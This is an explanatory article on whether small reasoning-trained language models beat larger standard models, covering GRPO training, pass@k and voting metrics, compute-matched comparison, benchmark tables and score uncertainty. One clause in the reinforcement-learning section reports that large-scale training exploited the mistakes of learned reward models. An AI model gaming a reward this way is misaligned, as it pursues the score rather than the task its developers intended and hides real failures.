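# Reasoning training and model size: whether small reasoning models can do what larger standard models cannot

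## What is being compared, and what would count as a new capability

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its size is the number of its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. For years the most dependable way to build a better model was to make it larger and train it on more text. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to write out their reasoning at length, often in thousands of tokens, before answering. Models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained this way have outscored much larger models without this training on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and some science tests.

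A small reasoning model may outscore a larger standard model because it has acquired a method that the larger one lacks. It may also just be more reliable on problems that the larger model solves occasionally, or use far more computation on each question. Higher scores alone therefore do not establish that the small model can do something the larger one cannot. Separating these explanations requires knowing how each kind of model is made and what a score measures.

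### From base model to reasoning model

Every model in the comparison starts as a base model, which developers have only pretrained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so after a mathematics problem it may write a solution, or it may write another problem, as if continuing a list of exercises.

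Instruction training turns a base model into a standard model. Developers first fine-tune the base model on example requests paired with good responses. They usually then apply reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's own responses and train it to make high-scoring ones more likely. At this stage, the scores typically come from a second model trained on human preferences. A standard model answers immediately or after brief working.

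A reasoning model has been trained, through rewards or examples, to write a long chain of thought between the question and its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without instruction training first. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, but didn't specify what the reasoning should contain. Responses grew steadily longer during training, and the model began to check earlier steps and change its approach. The resulting model, R1-Zero, tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek-AI therefore trained the released model, R1, on a set of readable examples before reinforcement learning, then added further rounds of both kinds of training.

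In distillation, a stronger teacher model writes solutions and a smaller student trains to reproduce them token by token, as in ordinary fine-tuning but with long chains of thought as the examples. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies one distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family that was further trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1. A distilled model is small when it runs, but it learned from a very large one. R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than many of the standard models that its students outscore.

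Some developers offer both long and short reasoning in one product. A thinking mode is a setting, or a separate variant of a model, that produces long reasoning before the answer; non-thinking mode leaves it out. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have such modes, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models offer low, medium and high reasoning effort. The same model can get quite different scores at different settings, so a table that gives only its name and size omits an important detail, the reasoning setting.

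### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train R1. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO omits that network and instead compares several attempts at the same problem with one another.

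1. The model writes a group of G answers to one problem, with some randomness so that they differ. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It does not grade the working.
3. Each answer gets an advantage: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
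4. The update makes the tokens of answers with positive advantages more probable and the tokens of answers with negative advantages less probable. A clipping rule limits the change in any one update, and many versions add a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

Checking answers is harder than it sounds because the same number can be written in many forms. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer. DeepSeek added a reward for using the tags correctly. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen large-scale training exploit their mistakes.

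Suppose a group has four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that divides by G − 1 rather than G when it computes the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5.) Every token of the right answer gets the same 1.73, including tokens in steps that were useless or mistaken. Over many groups, the steps that tend to occur in right answers become more likely.

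If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage comes out as 0. The model learns nothing from the four attempts. The same happens when all four answers are right. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update for a problem equals the group's standard deviation times the contrast between its right and wrong answers. With k right answers out of G, that standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the answers are right and falls to zero when all are right or all are wrong.

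This all-fail case matters most for small models. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the attempts in a group of size G all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With groups of 16, this happens about 0.3% of the time for a model that solves the problem 30% of the time, but 85% of the time for a weaker model that solves it 1% of the time. When p is small, the chance of a useful group, one with mixed results, is roughly G × p (*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so a problem solved once in 10,000 attempts would produce a useful group of 16 about once in 600 groups. At p = 0, no group size helps. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with p at or very near zero the "dead zone".

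Bay and Yearick estimated how often a group of answers gives no signal, using the rates at which Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, had solved 215,608 mathematics problems in 64 attempts each. With groups of eight, on average 44% of the problems would give no signal because they were too hard or too easy. *DAPO* discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more until the batch is full. Adding that step to a run on a 32-billion-parameter model raised its score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. The step avoids wasted updates, but it cannot produce a right answer to a problem the model never solves.

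*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and the model's performance. This is weak evidence that the missing training signal does harm, since a weaker model would fail every attempt more often anyway. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, ran a cleaner test. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each and asked it to name the path from the centre to a given end point. The model never sampled a right answer, and neither a close relative of GRPO nor three methods meant to improve learning from sparse rewards helped. All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model's initial accuracy was about 20%.

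Mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes did help. The model then learned the ten-branch task too, with the same training algorithm. It had therefore been large enough for the task but had lacked a first success to learn from. Easier graphs with only two branches, or with branches only two nodes long, could be solved by shortcuts that failed on the large graph, and adding them did not improve performance on it.

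Ordinary mathematics shows a similar but less clear pattern. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025) found that early attempts by a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters often contained no correct answer. GRPO raised that model's score from 23.4% to 33.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, but only from 0.36% to 0.6% on the much harder AIME. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 58.2% to 73.8% on MATH-500 and from 6.67% to 12.08% on AIME. So the smallest model did learn, but mainly on the test where it already had some success.

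A reward can also stay at zero because the model solves problems but writes its answers in the wrong form, which the checker scores the same as failing to solve them. In *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to training on one or a few processors, Verma (2026) recommends inspecting the code that extracts the answer, the format reward, and the variance within groups.

### What the tests ask for

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has two papers a year, each with 15 problems whose answers are integers from 0 to 999. In one 2024 problem, 900 residents all own candy hearts, 195 of them own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. Exactly two of the four things are owned by 437 residents, and exactly three by 234. Let x be the number who own all four, which is the answer required. Then 229 − x residents own only one thing, and counting possessions gives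 2024 = (229 − x) + 2 × 437 + 3 × 234 + 4x, so x = 73. The difficulty lies in choosing the right way to count and calculating without a slip, since the problem needs no obscure knowledge. Many AIME problems need much longer chains of reasoning than this one.

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. A solver needs specialised facts and usually has to reason from them as well. ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles in which several people live in a row of houses, each with a different pet, drink and so on, and a list of clues determines who has what. The text contains everything needed, so the solver has to combine the clues and keep track of what they rule out.

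LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems with their publication dates, so testers can choose problems newer than a model's training data. A solution counts only if the program passes a set of tests. Yue and colleagues used 279 problems from version 5, dated August 2024 to January 2025. SimpleQA tests recall with short questions about facts such as dates and names. It is a useful contrast because a long chain of reasoning cannot derive a fact that the model never stored.

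### One attempt, a vote, or many attempts

The usual score is pass@1, the average share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Testers often sample each problem many times and average the results, because in a single run on 30 AIME problems, one answer changes the score by more than three percentage points.

Majority voting also samples many answers, but it submits only the most common one. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that "plurality" would be the better word, since the winning answer need not have more than half the votes. Voting helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer. If a wrong answer is the most common, drawing more samples makes voting more likely to select it.

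pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Here nobody has to pick out the right attempt, so pass@k measures what a model can reach and says little about what a user would receive. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Take a problem that a model solves 1% of the time. In 256 attempts the chance of no success at all is 0.99^256, or about 7.6%, so its pass@256 is about 92%. Yet only two or three of the 256 answers would be right on average, and a vote would almost surely miss them.

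In practice p is unknown. Testers draw n attempts, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 10 attempts, 2 of them right, and k = 5, it is 56/252, and the estimate is 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the simpler formula would give 67%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the estimator above is unbiased. Testers apply it to each problem separately and then average over the benchmark.

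The order of those steps matters because two models with the same benchmark score at pass@1 can have very different scores at pass@256. If both score 1% at pass@1, a model that solves every problem on 1% of attempts would score 92% at pass@256, while a model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest would still score 1%.

Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 answers from the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 to each of 120 competition problems and found that the measures diverged. Single-attempt accuracy was 75.6%. A vote over all 80 answers was right on 78.3% of problems, and at least one of the 80 answers was right on 91.7% (pass@80). So on about one problem in eight, the model produced a right answer that the vote did not choose.

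### Three readings of the claim

The claim that a small reasoning model can do what a larger standard model cannot may mean that the small model scores higher per attempt, that it scores higher for the same compute, or that it solves problems the larger model doesn't solve even in many attempts. The first and third can favor different models. For example, on a hypothetical set of 100 problems, a small model might always solve the same 60 and never the other 40, while a large model solves each problem with probability 0.3 per attempt. The small model scores higher per attempt, 60% to 30%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the large model almost certainly solves all 100, while the small model still solves 60.

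The per-attempt claim is the easiest to support. It requires testing both models at their default settings on the same problems, which neither saw in training, and averaging pass@1 over enough samples. This comparison may be all that matters to someone choosing a model. But default settings allow the reasoning model to write thousands of tokens and the standard model a few hundred, so the reasoning model's higher score may only reflect the extra tokens it writes for each question.

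A comparison at equal compute has to include that work. Compute is commonly measured in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOPs per active parameter, plus compute for attending to earlier text, which grows with the length of that text. Suppose the small model in the invented case has 7 billion parameters and writes 16,000 tokens, while the large one has 70 billion and writes 400. The small model then uses about four times as much compute per answer, so the large one should get four attempts. If a program can check the answers, as unit tests can for code, those four attempts solve 76% of the problems, compared with the small model's 60%. Without a checker, the large model's final answer has to be chosen by a vote among its attempts, and the result depends on how often its wrong answers agree.

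Parameter counts can be misleading. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but as a mixture-of-experts model it uses only 37 billion for each token. A 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters needs nearly as much compute per token, and more compute in total once its answers are about 16% longer. Hariri and colleagues stress that equal numbers of attempts do not mean equal compute either. In their tests of gpt-oss-20b, 16% of the high-effort answers reached a limit of 81,920 tokens, while none of the low-effort ones did. A fair comparison would plot accuracy against total compute for both models, including discarded attempts and any checking or voting. Whether to add the compute used for training, and for a distilled model the compute used for its teacher, depends on whether the question is about running a model or building one.

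Only the claim about many attempts concerns a new capability in the strict sense, and it requires the most evidence. Both models need many samples per problem, and the results have to be listed problem by problem, because two models with the same pass@k may solve different problems. The large model also needs a prompt to work step by step and a high enough output limit to do so. Otherwise, its failures may reflect a habit of answering briefly rather than an inability to solve the problems. Even with these conditions met, a model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

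Successes also need checking, because pass@k counts lucky guesses. On four-option questions like those in GPQA Diamond, blind guessing reaches a pass@16 of 99%, so large-k results are nearly worthless unless someone checks the reasoning. Integer answers are safer, though 256 random guesses between 0 and 999 would still hit an AIME answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed AIME problems that a model could occasionally answer correctly without any working, which left 18 of 30, and read the chains of thought behind rare successes by hand. They also note that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts. A claim that a model cannot solve a problem must therefore specify the number of attempts, and that number should be practical to run.

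## Published scores of small reasoning models and larger standard models

The claim reached a wide audience through the score tables that developers publish with new models. Nearly all the scores are pass@1, so they show which model does better per attempt. The tables give little information about how the models compare at equal compute, and almost none about which problems the larger model could solve given many attempts.

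### The tables that made the claim known

In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI released R1 and six smaller models distilled from it. The company fine-tuned four Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and did no reinforcement learning on them. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the six with two leading standard models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figures below are percentages, except in the last column, which shows chess-style ratings on the programming contest site Codeforces.

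| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 13.4 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 26.7 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 717 |
| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
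| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| R1 student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME and nearly twice as high as Claude. On GPQA Diamond, it scored lower than both and only nine points above random guessing. Even the 32-billion-parameter student scored below Claude on that test, and the 70-billion-parameter student only matched it. On programming, the smallest student earned a better Codeforces rating than either standard model but solved only about half as many LiveCodeBench problems as GPT-4o.

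The voting column offers a partial check on whether the standard models just needed more attempts. Claude's vote over 64 answers scored 26.7%, below a single answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter student. DeepSeek-AI also tried voting on 366 other competition problems, where R1 scored 61.8% with one answer. Sixteen answers from GPT-4o used more tokens than that one answer, but the vote barely improved on GPT-4o's single-attempt score of 24.7%. DeepSeek-AI's explanation is that separate attempts cannot build on one another, whereas a model can correct earlier steps within a long chain of thought. The table doesn't give pass@64 for either standard model, so they may have occasionally solved some of the problems they lost in the vote.

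Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) added logic puzzles to the comparison. It lists thinking and non-thinking models separately, but the table below puts Qwen3-14B in thinking mode beside four larger models that answer without long reasoning. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of a widely used set of exam questions on dozens of subjects, and INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages.

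| | Qwen3-14B, thinking | Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (November 2024) | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 14B | 235B | 671B | undisclosed | 402B |
| Active parameters | 14B | 22B | 37B | undisclosed | 17B |
| ZebraLogic | 88.5 | 37.7 | 42.1 | 27.4 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.3 | 40.1 | 39.2 | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.4 | 24.7 | 28.8 | 7.6 | 15.9 |
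| LiveCodeBench v5 | 63.5 | 35.3 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 37.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.0 | 62.9 | 59.1 | 46.0 | 69.8 |
| MMLU-Redux | 88.6 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| INCLUDE | 71.7 | 75.6 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 80.9 |

Qwen3-14B scores 46 points higher than the best of the four larger models on ZebraLogic and about 40 points higher on each year's AIME. On GPQA Diamond, it beats three of them by margins ranging from narrow to clear, but loses to Llama 4 Maverick. Three of the four larger models score higher than Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Redux, and all four do on INCLUDE.

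ZebraLogic results probably overstate the advantage of small reasoning models on logic in general. On AutoLogi, the other logic test in the same tables, Qwen3-14B scores 89.2%, only six points above Qwen3-235B in non-thinking mode. Some small reasoning models also do badly on ZebraLogic. The 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which easily beat GPT-4o on AIME, scores 4.9%.

A third well-known comparison is between two OpenAI models. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, February 2025) described GPT-4.5 as the company's largest chat model so far and compared it with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI did not disclose either model's size, but Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of 4 or 5 trillion parameters for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is therefore clearly the larger model, though the size of the gap is unknown.

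| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| GPQA | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid freelance programming jobs) | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| SimpleQA | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |

With high reasoning effort, o3-mini scored 51 points above GPT-4.5 on AIME and eight points above it on the science questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.5 was right about four times as often as o3-mini. Each model scored higher on one of the two software tests, so these results don't establish which is better at coding in general. GPT-4.5 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o on AIME without any training in long reasoning. Larger-scale training evidently still improved mathematics, but by much less than reasoning training did.

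### Scores in 2026

These comparisons are now dated, partly because developers have nearly stopped making large standard models. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news article, suggested that GPT-4.5 might be OpenAI's last model without reasoning. OpenAI soon scheduled it for removal, as *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives* reported, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4.5 (Preview)* page lists it as deprecated. Anyone can still run older models whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. The only up-to-date alternative is to switch off thinking in a newer model. This is an imperfect substitute for a standard model, because the newer model has had reasoning training and may use it even in a short answer.

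Small reasoning models have improved greatly. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest AIME score for a model of about 3 billion parameters. The team, at the Chinese company Sina Weibo, started from a Qwen base model for programming, fine-tuned it on solutions written by stronger models, and then applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, code and science problems. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) gives scores from October 2026 for models of around 30 billion parameters, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers the largest models with public weights. The table below draws on all three. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across academic subjects.

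| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 3B | 94.3 | 70.2 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 4B | 84.0 | 76.2 | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 27B | 94.1 | 84.2 | 23.1 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30B | 30B | 94.7 | 83.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 31B | 89.2 | 85.7 | 23.6 |
| Beam | 501B | 23B | 97.7 | 90.6 | 36.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 744B | 40B | 99.2 | 91.2 | 40.5 |
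| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 748B | 16B | – | 90.9 | 39.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | – | 93.5 | 46.9 |

The large models in this table are also reasoning models, so the small ones are no longer alone in thinking at length. Even so, VibeThinker, with 3 billion parameters, comes within five points of the best AIME score listed. It also matches some slightly older, much larger models in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, who report 94.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion parameters) and 93.3% for Kimi K2.5 (one trillion). On GPQA Diamond, those two models score 82.4% and 87.6%, well ahead of VibeThinker's 70.2%.

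Using more compute on each question did not close that gap. Xu and colleagues had VibeThinker write 32 solutions to each problem, pick out five key claims in each and check them, then choose the answer with the most reliable support. This raised its AIME 2026 score to 97.1%, but its GPQA Diamond score to only 72.9%.

They also tested the model on recent contests from LeetCode, a programming practice site. It passed every hidden test on 123 of 128 submissions, compared with 111 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The contests ran from late April to the end of May 2026, shortly before the report appeared, so memorised solutions are less likely than on an older benchmark. But the 128 submissions were four attempts at each of only 32 problems, so a few problems could change the ranking.

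*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for a distilled model with 4 billion parameters. The model scored higher than Nvidia's Nemotron-Ultra-253B on AIME 2025 (83.3% to 72.5%) but lower on GPQA Diamond (68.4% to 76.0%).

The mixture-of-experts models in the table help separate the effect of stored parameters from that of computation per token. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses 16 billion parameters per token, about half as many as Gemma 4 31B, but has 748 billion in total. It scores 39.1% on HLE, while the three models near 30 billion parameters score between 22% and 24%. This gap would make sense if HLE questions depend on how much a model has stored, although the models also differ in training data and methods.

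None of these figures compares a small reasoning model with a large current model that answers without thinking. The closest comparison is in *Rotate2Think* (2026), a study of a technique for improving reasoning. In its tests, Google's Gemma 4 31B, run with thinking off and in a compressed 4-bit version, outperformed two smaller models with thinking on.

| Model and mode | AIME 2026 | Mean tokens | GPQA Diamond | Mean tokens |
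|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, non-thinking | 80.0 | 2,119 | 74.2 | 1,284 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 70.0 | 20,609 | 67.2 | 8,018 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, thinking | 43.3 | 6,829 | 58.7 | 3,646 |

The larger model scored higher on both tests while generating far fewer tokens. On AIME it also used slightly less compute per answer than Qwen3 4B, assuming two FLOPs per parameter per token. The difference between 80% and 70% is only three problems out of 30, but Gemma 4's score is not due to chance in a single test run, since the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) also lists a Gemma 4 model at 80.0% on AIME 2026 with thinking off.

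VibeThinker would still beat Gemma 4 31B in non-thinking mode on mathematics, where it scores 94.3%, and lose on science, where it scores 70.2%. The models distilled from R1 had similar results against Claude. Reasoning training alone was enough for small models to overtake the large standard models of 2024, but in 2026 only an unusually well-trained small model can overtake a good non-thinking mode.

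### How the advantage varies by task

The Qwen3 models are the best example because Alibaba released them in many sizes and tested them all the same way. The table compares their thinking-mode scores with GPT-4o's. Alibaba trained the models with up to 14 billion parameters by distillation. It trained the 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and used it as one of the teachers for the smaller models.

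| Test | GPT-4o | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 27.4 | 30.3 | 63.2 | 81.0 | 84.8 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 48.3 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 81.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.0 | 27.9 | 40.1 | 55.9 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 87.0 | 55.6 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 87.5 | 88.6 | 90.9 |
| INCLUDE | 78.8 | 35.9 | 51.8 | 61.8 | 67.8 | 71.7 | 73.7 |

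The smallest thinking model that outscores GPT-4o has 0.6 billion parameters on ZebraLogic, 1.7 billion on AIME 2024, 4 billion on GPQA Diamond and 8 billion on MMLU-Redux. On INCLUDE, even the 32-billion-parameter model scores five points below GPT-4o. Some of these thresholds depend on differences of less than a point and could easily shift by one model size. The overall order is more dependable, with smaller models sufficing on benchmarks whose questions supply more of the information needed to answer them.

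ZebraLogic puzzles include all the information needed to solve them. AIME requires standard school mathematics, which even small models have seen many times in training, and GPQA Diamond also requires specialised facts. MMLU-Redux and INCLUDE mostly test recall, although INCLUDE scores also depend on how well a model handles each of the benchmark's 44 languages. SimpleQA is a purer test of recall, and o3-mini scored 23 points below even GPT-4o on it.

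Xu and colleagues hypothesize from this pattern that a model needs few parameters to search for solutions, satisfy constraints and correct errors, but many to store broad knowledge, because each fact takes up its own space. VibeThinker's scores are consistent with this hypothesis but do not separate the effect of size from that of training. Its training concentrated on problems with checkable answers, which may explain some of its weakness on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger and scores six points higher on that test, though ten points lower on AIME 2026.

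The science gap also depends on which large models are compared. In early 2025, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond. By mid-2026, VibeThinker had passed Claude's score with a tenth of the distilled model's parameters, and Qwen3.5-4B had passed GPT-4.5's. Small models still trail large ones on this test mainly because large models have also been trained to reason. Older standard models had more stored knowledge, but it did not keep them ahead on questions that also require reasoning.

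### What the tables leave uncontrolled

Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o differ in much more than size and the use of long reasoning, because they come from different companies that used different pretraining data and methods. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) offers a better-matched comparison, between models from one family. The version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from R1 scores 50.4% on AIME 2024, while Llama 3.3 70B scores 22.5% and Llama 3.1 405B scores 23.3%. On GPQA Diamond the three score 49.0%, 46.7% and 50.7%. The small reasoning model therefore still leads in mathematics when the larger model comes from the same developer and generation, and in science it roughly equals a model 50 times its size.

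Wani and colleagues describe the student's scores in this table as their own measurements, but the numbers are identical to DeepSeek's and so add no independent confirmation. They label models made without distillation "vanilla", and some of the scores under that label are reasoning results. For example, the 76% they list for "vanilla" Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 is its thinking-mode score in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which gives a non-thinking score of 29.1%.

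Even within a family, when a model was trained can matter more than its size. Gemma 3 27B, a standard model, scored 20.8% on AIME 2026, according to Google's figures quoted in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026). Gemma 4 31B, only slightly larger but a generation newer, scored 80.0% with thinking off in the *Rotate2Think* tests. A small 2026 model would therefore compare well with a large 2025 model even if long reasoning contributed nothing. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the E2B model roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of its parameters, but that result combines the effects of newer pretraining and reasoning training.

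The mix of pretraining data has changed too. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. About 5 trillion of those tokens came in a stage with extra science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. As a result, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model performs about as well as the previous generation's 32-billion-parameter one, before any reasoning training. The smallest models distilled from R1 also had a head start in mathematics, because DeepSeek built the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter ones on Qwen models specialised in the subject.

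*Does Reasoning Require Scale?*, a February 2026 blog post, compares models at the smallest sizes. MobileLLM-R1, with 950 million parameters and distilled reasoning, scores 15.5% on AIME, while the general-purpose models OLMo-2 and SmolLM-2, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, score below 1%. The post acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair and attributes the gap to training. Size can't explain the smaller model's lead, but the scores don't show whether it came from the reasoning examples, the choice of pretraining data, or both.

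Output length differs roughly tenfold in many of these tables. GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens on DeepSeek's 366 competition problems, while R1 averaged 8,793. Alibaba allowed up to 38,912 tokens per AIME answer. Models can also write long answers in "non-thinking" mode. Gemma 4 31B wrote about three times as much in that mode as GPT-4o did, though on a different set of problems.

Test conditions also vary. Alibaba used one LiveCodeBench prompt for non-thinking models and a looser one for thinking models. Developers also often copy rivals' scores from other reports. GPT-4o's GPQA score is 46.0%, 49.9% and 53.6% in three of the tables above, partly because the tables cover different versions of the model. A lead of two or three points therefore means little when different companies tested the models.

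Most of the small models, like R1's students, were distilled from a larger teacher. Qwen3-14B learned from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B, and it outscores Qwen3-235B on puzzles when the larger model's thinking mode is off. Meta went further with Muse Glimmer, training it for most of pretraining to match the token probabilities of Muse Spark, a much larger model, and later training it on Muse Spark's reasoning as well. Wani and colleagues calculate that distilling an 8-billion-parameter model takes 2,000 times less compute than training one from scratch, but their calculation leaves out the pretraining of both teacher and student.

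A small model can also beat GPT-4o at mathematics without training on a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek-AI applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, too early for its training data to include output from the first public reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version of the same model and 9.3% for GPT-4o. R1's 7-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o by much more, scoring 55.5%, but it learned from R1's solutions.

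## How far the benchmark scores can be trusted

A small model's lead in a published table might be due to chance, to details of how the developer ran the test, or to test problems that the model saw during training. Any of these can shift a score by more than some of the gaps reported above.

### Standard errors

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of the similar questions its makers could have chosen. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of such questions. For a model that answers a share p of N questions correctly, with one attempt at each, it is √(p(1 − p) / N). That gives 8.4 points for a score of 70% on one year's 30 AIME problems, and 3.5 points for 60% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the model's true AIME score could be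 from 54% to 86%.

Part of this uncertainty is sampling noise, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The rest comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that averaging repeated runs removes the sampling noise but not the noise from the questions. For example, if a model has a 70% chance of solving each AIME problem, averaging many runs would measure its score almost exactly. A model that always solves the same 21 of 30 problems and always fails the other nine would score 70% in every run, yet it might easily solve 18 or 24 of a different 30.

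Real models fall in between. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, ran R1's 32-billion-parameter student on AIME 2024 64 times. It averaged 71.8%, and the individual scores had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so sampling noise in the average is about 0.7 points. But the formula gives a standard error of 8.2 points for a single run, and subtracting the variance from sampling noise leaves about 6.3 points, which only more questions, not more runs, would reduce.

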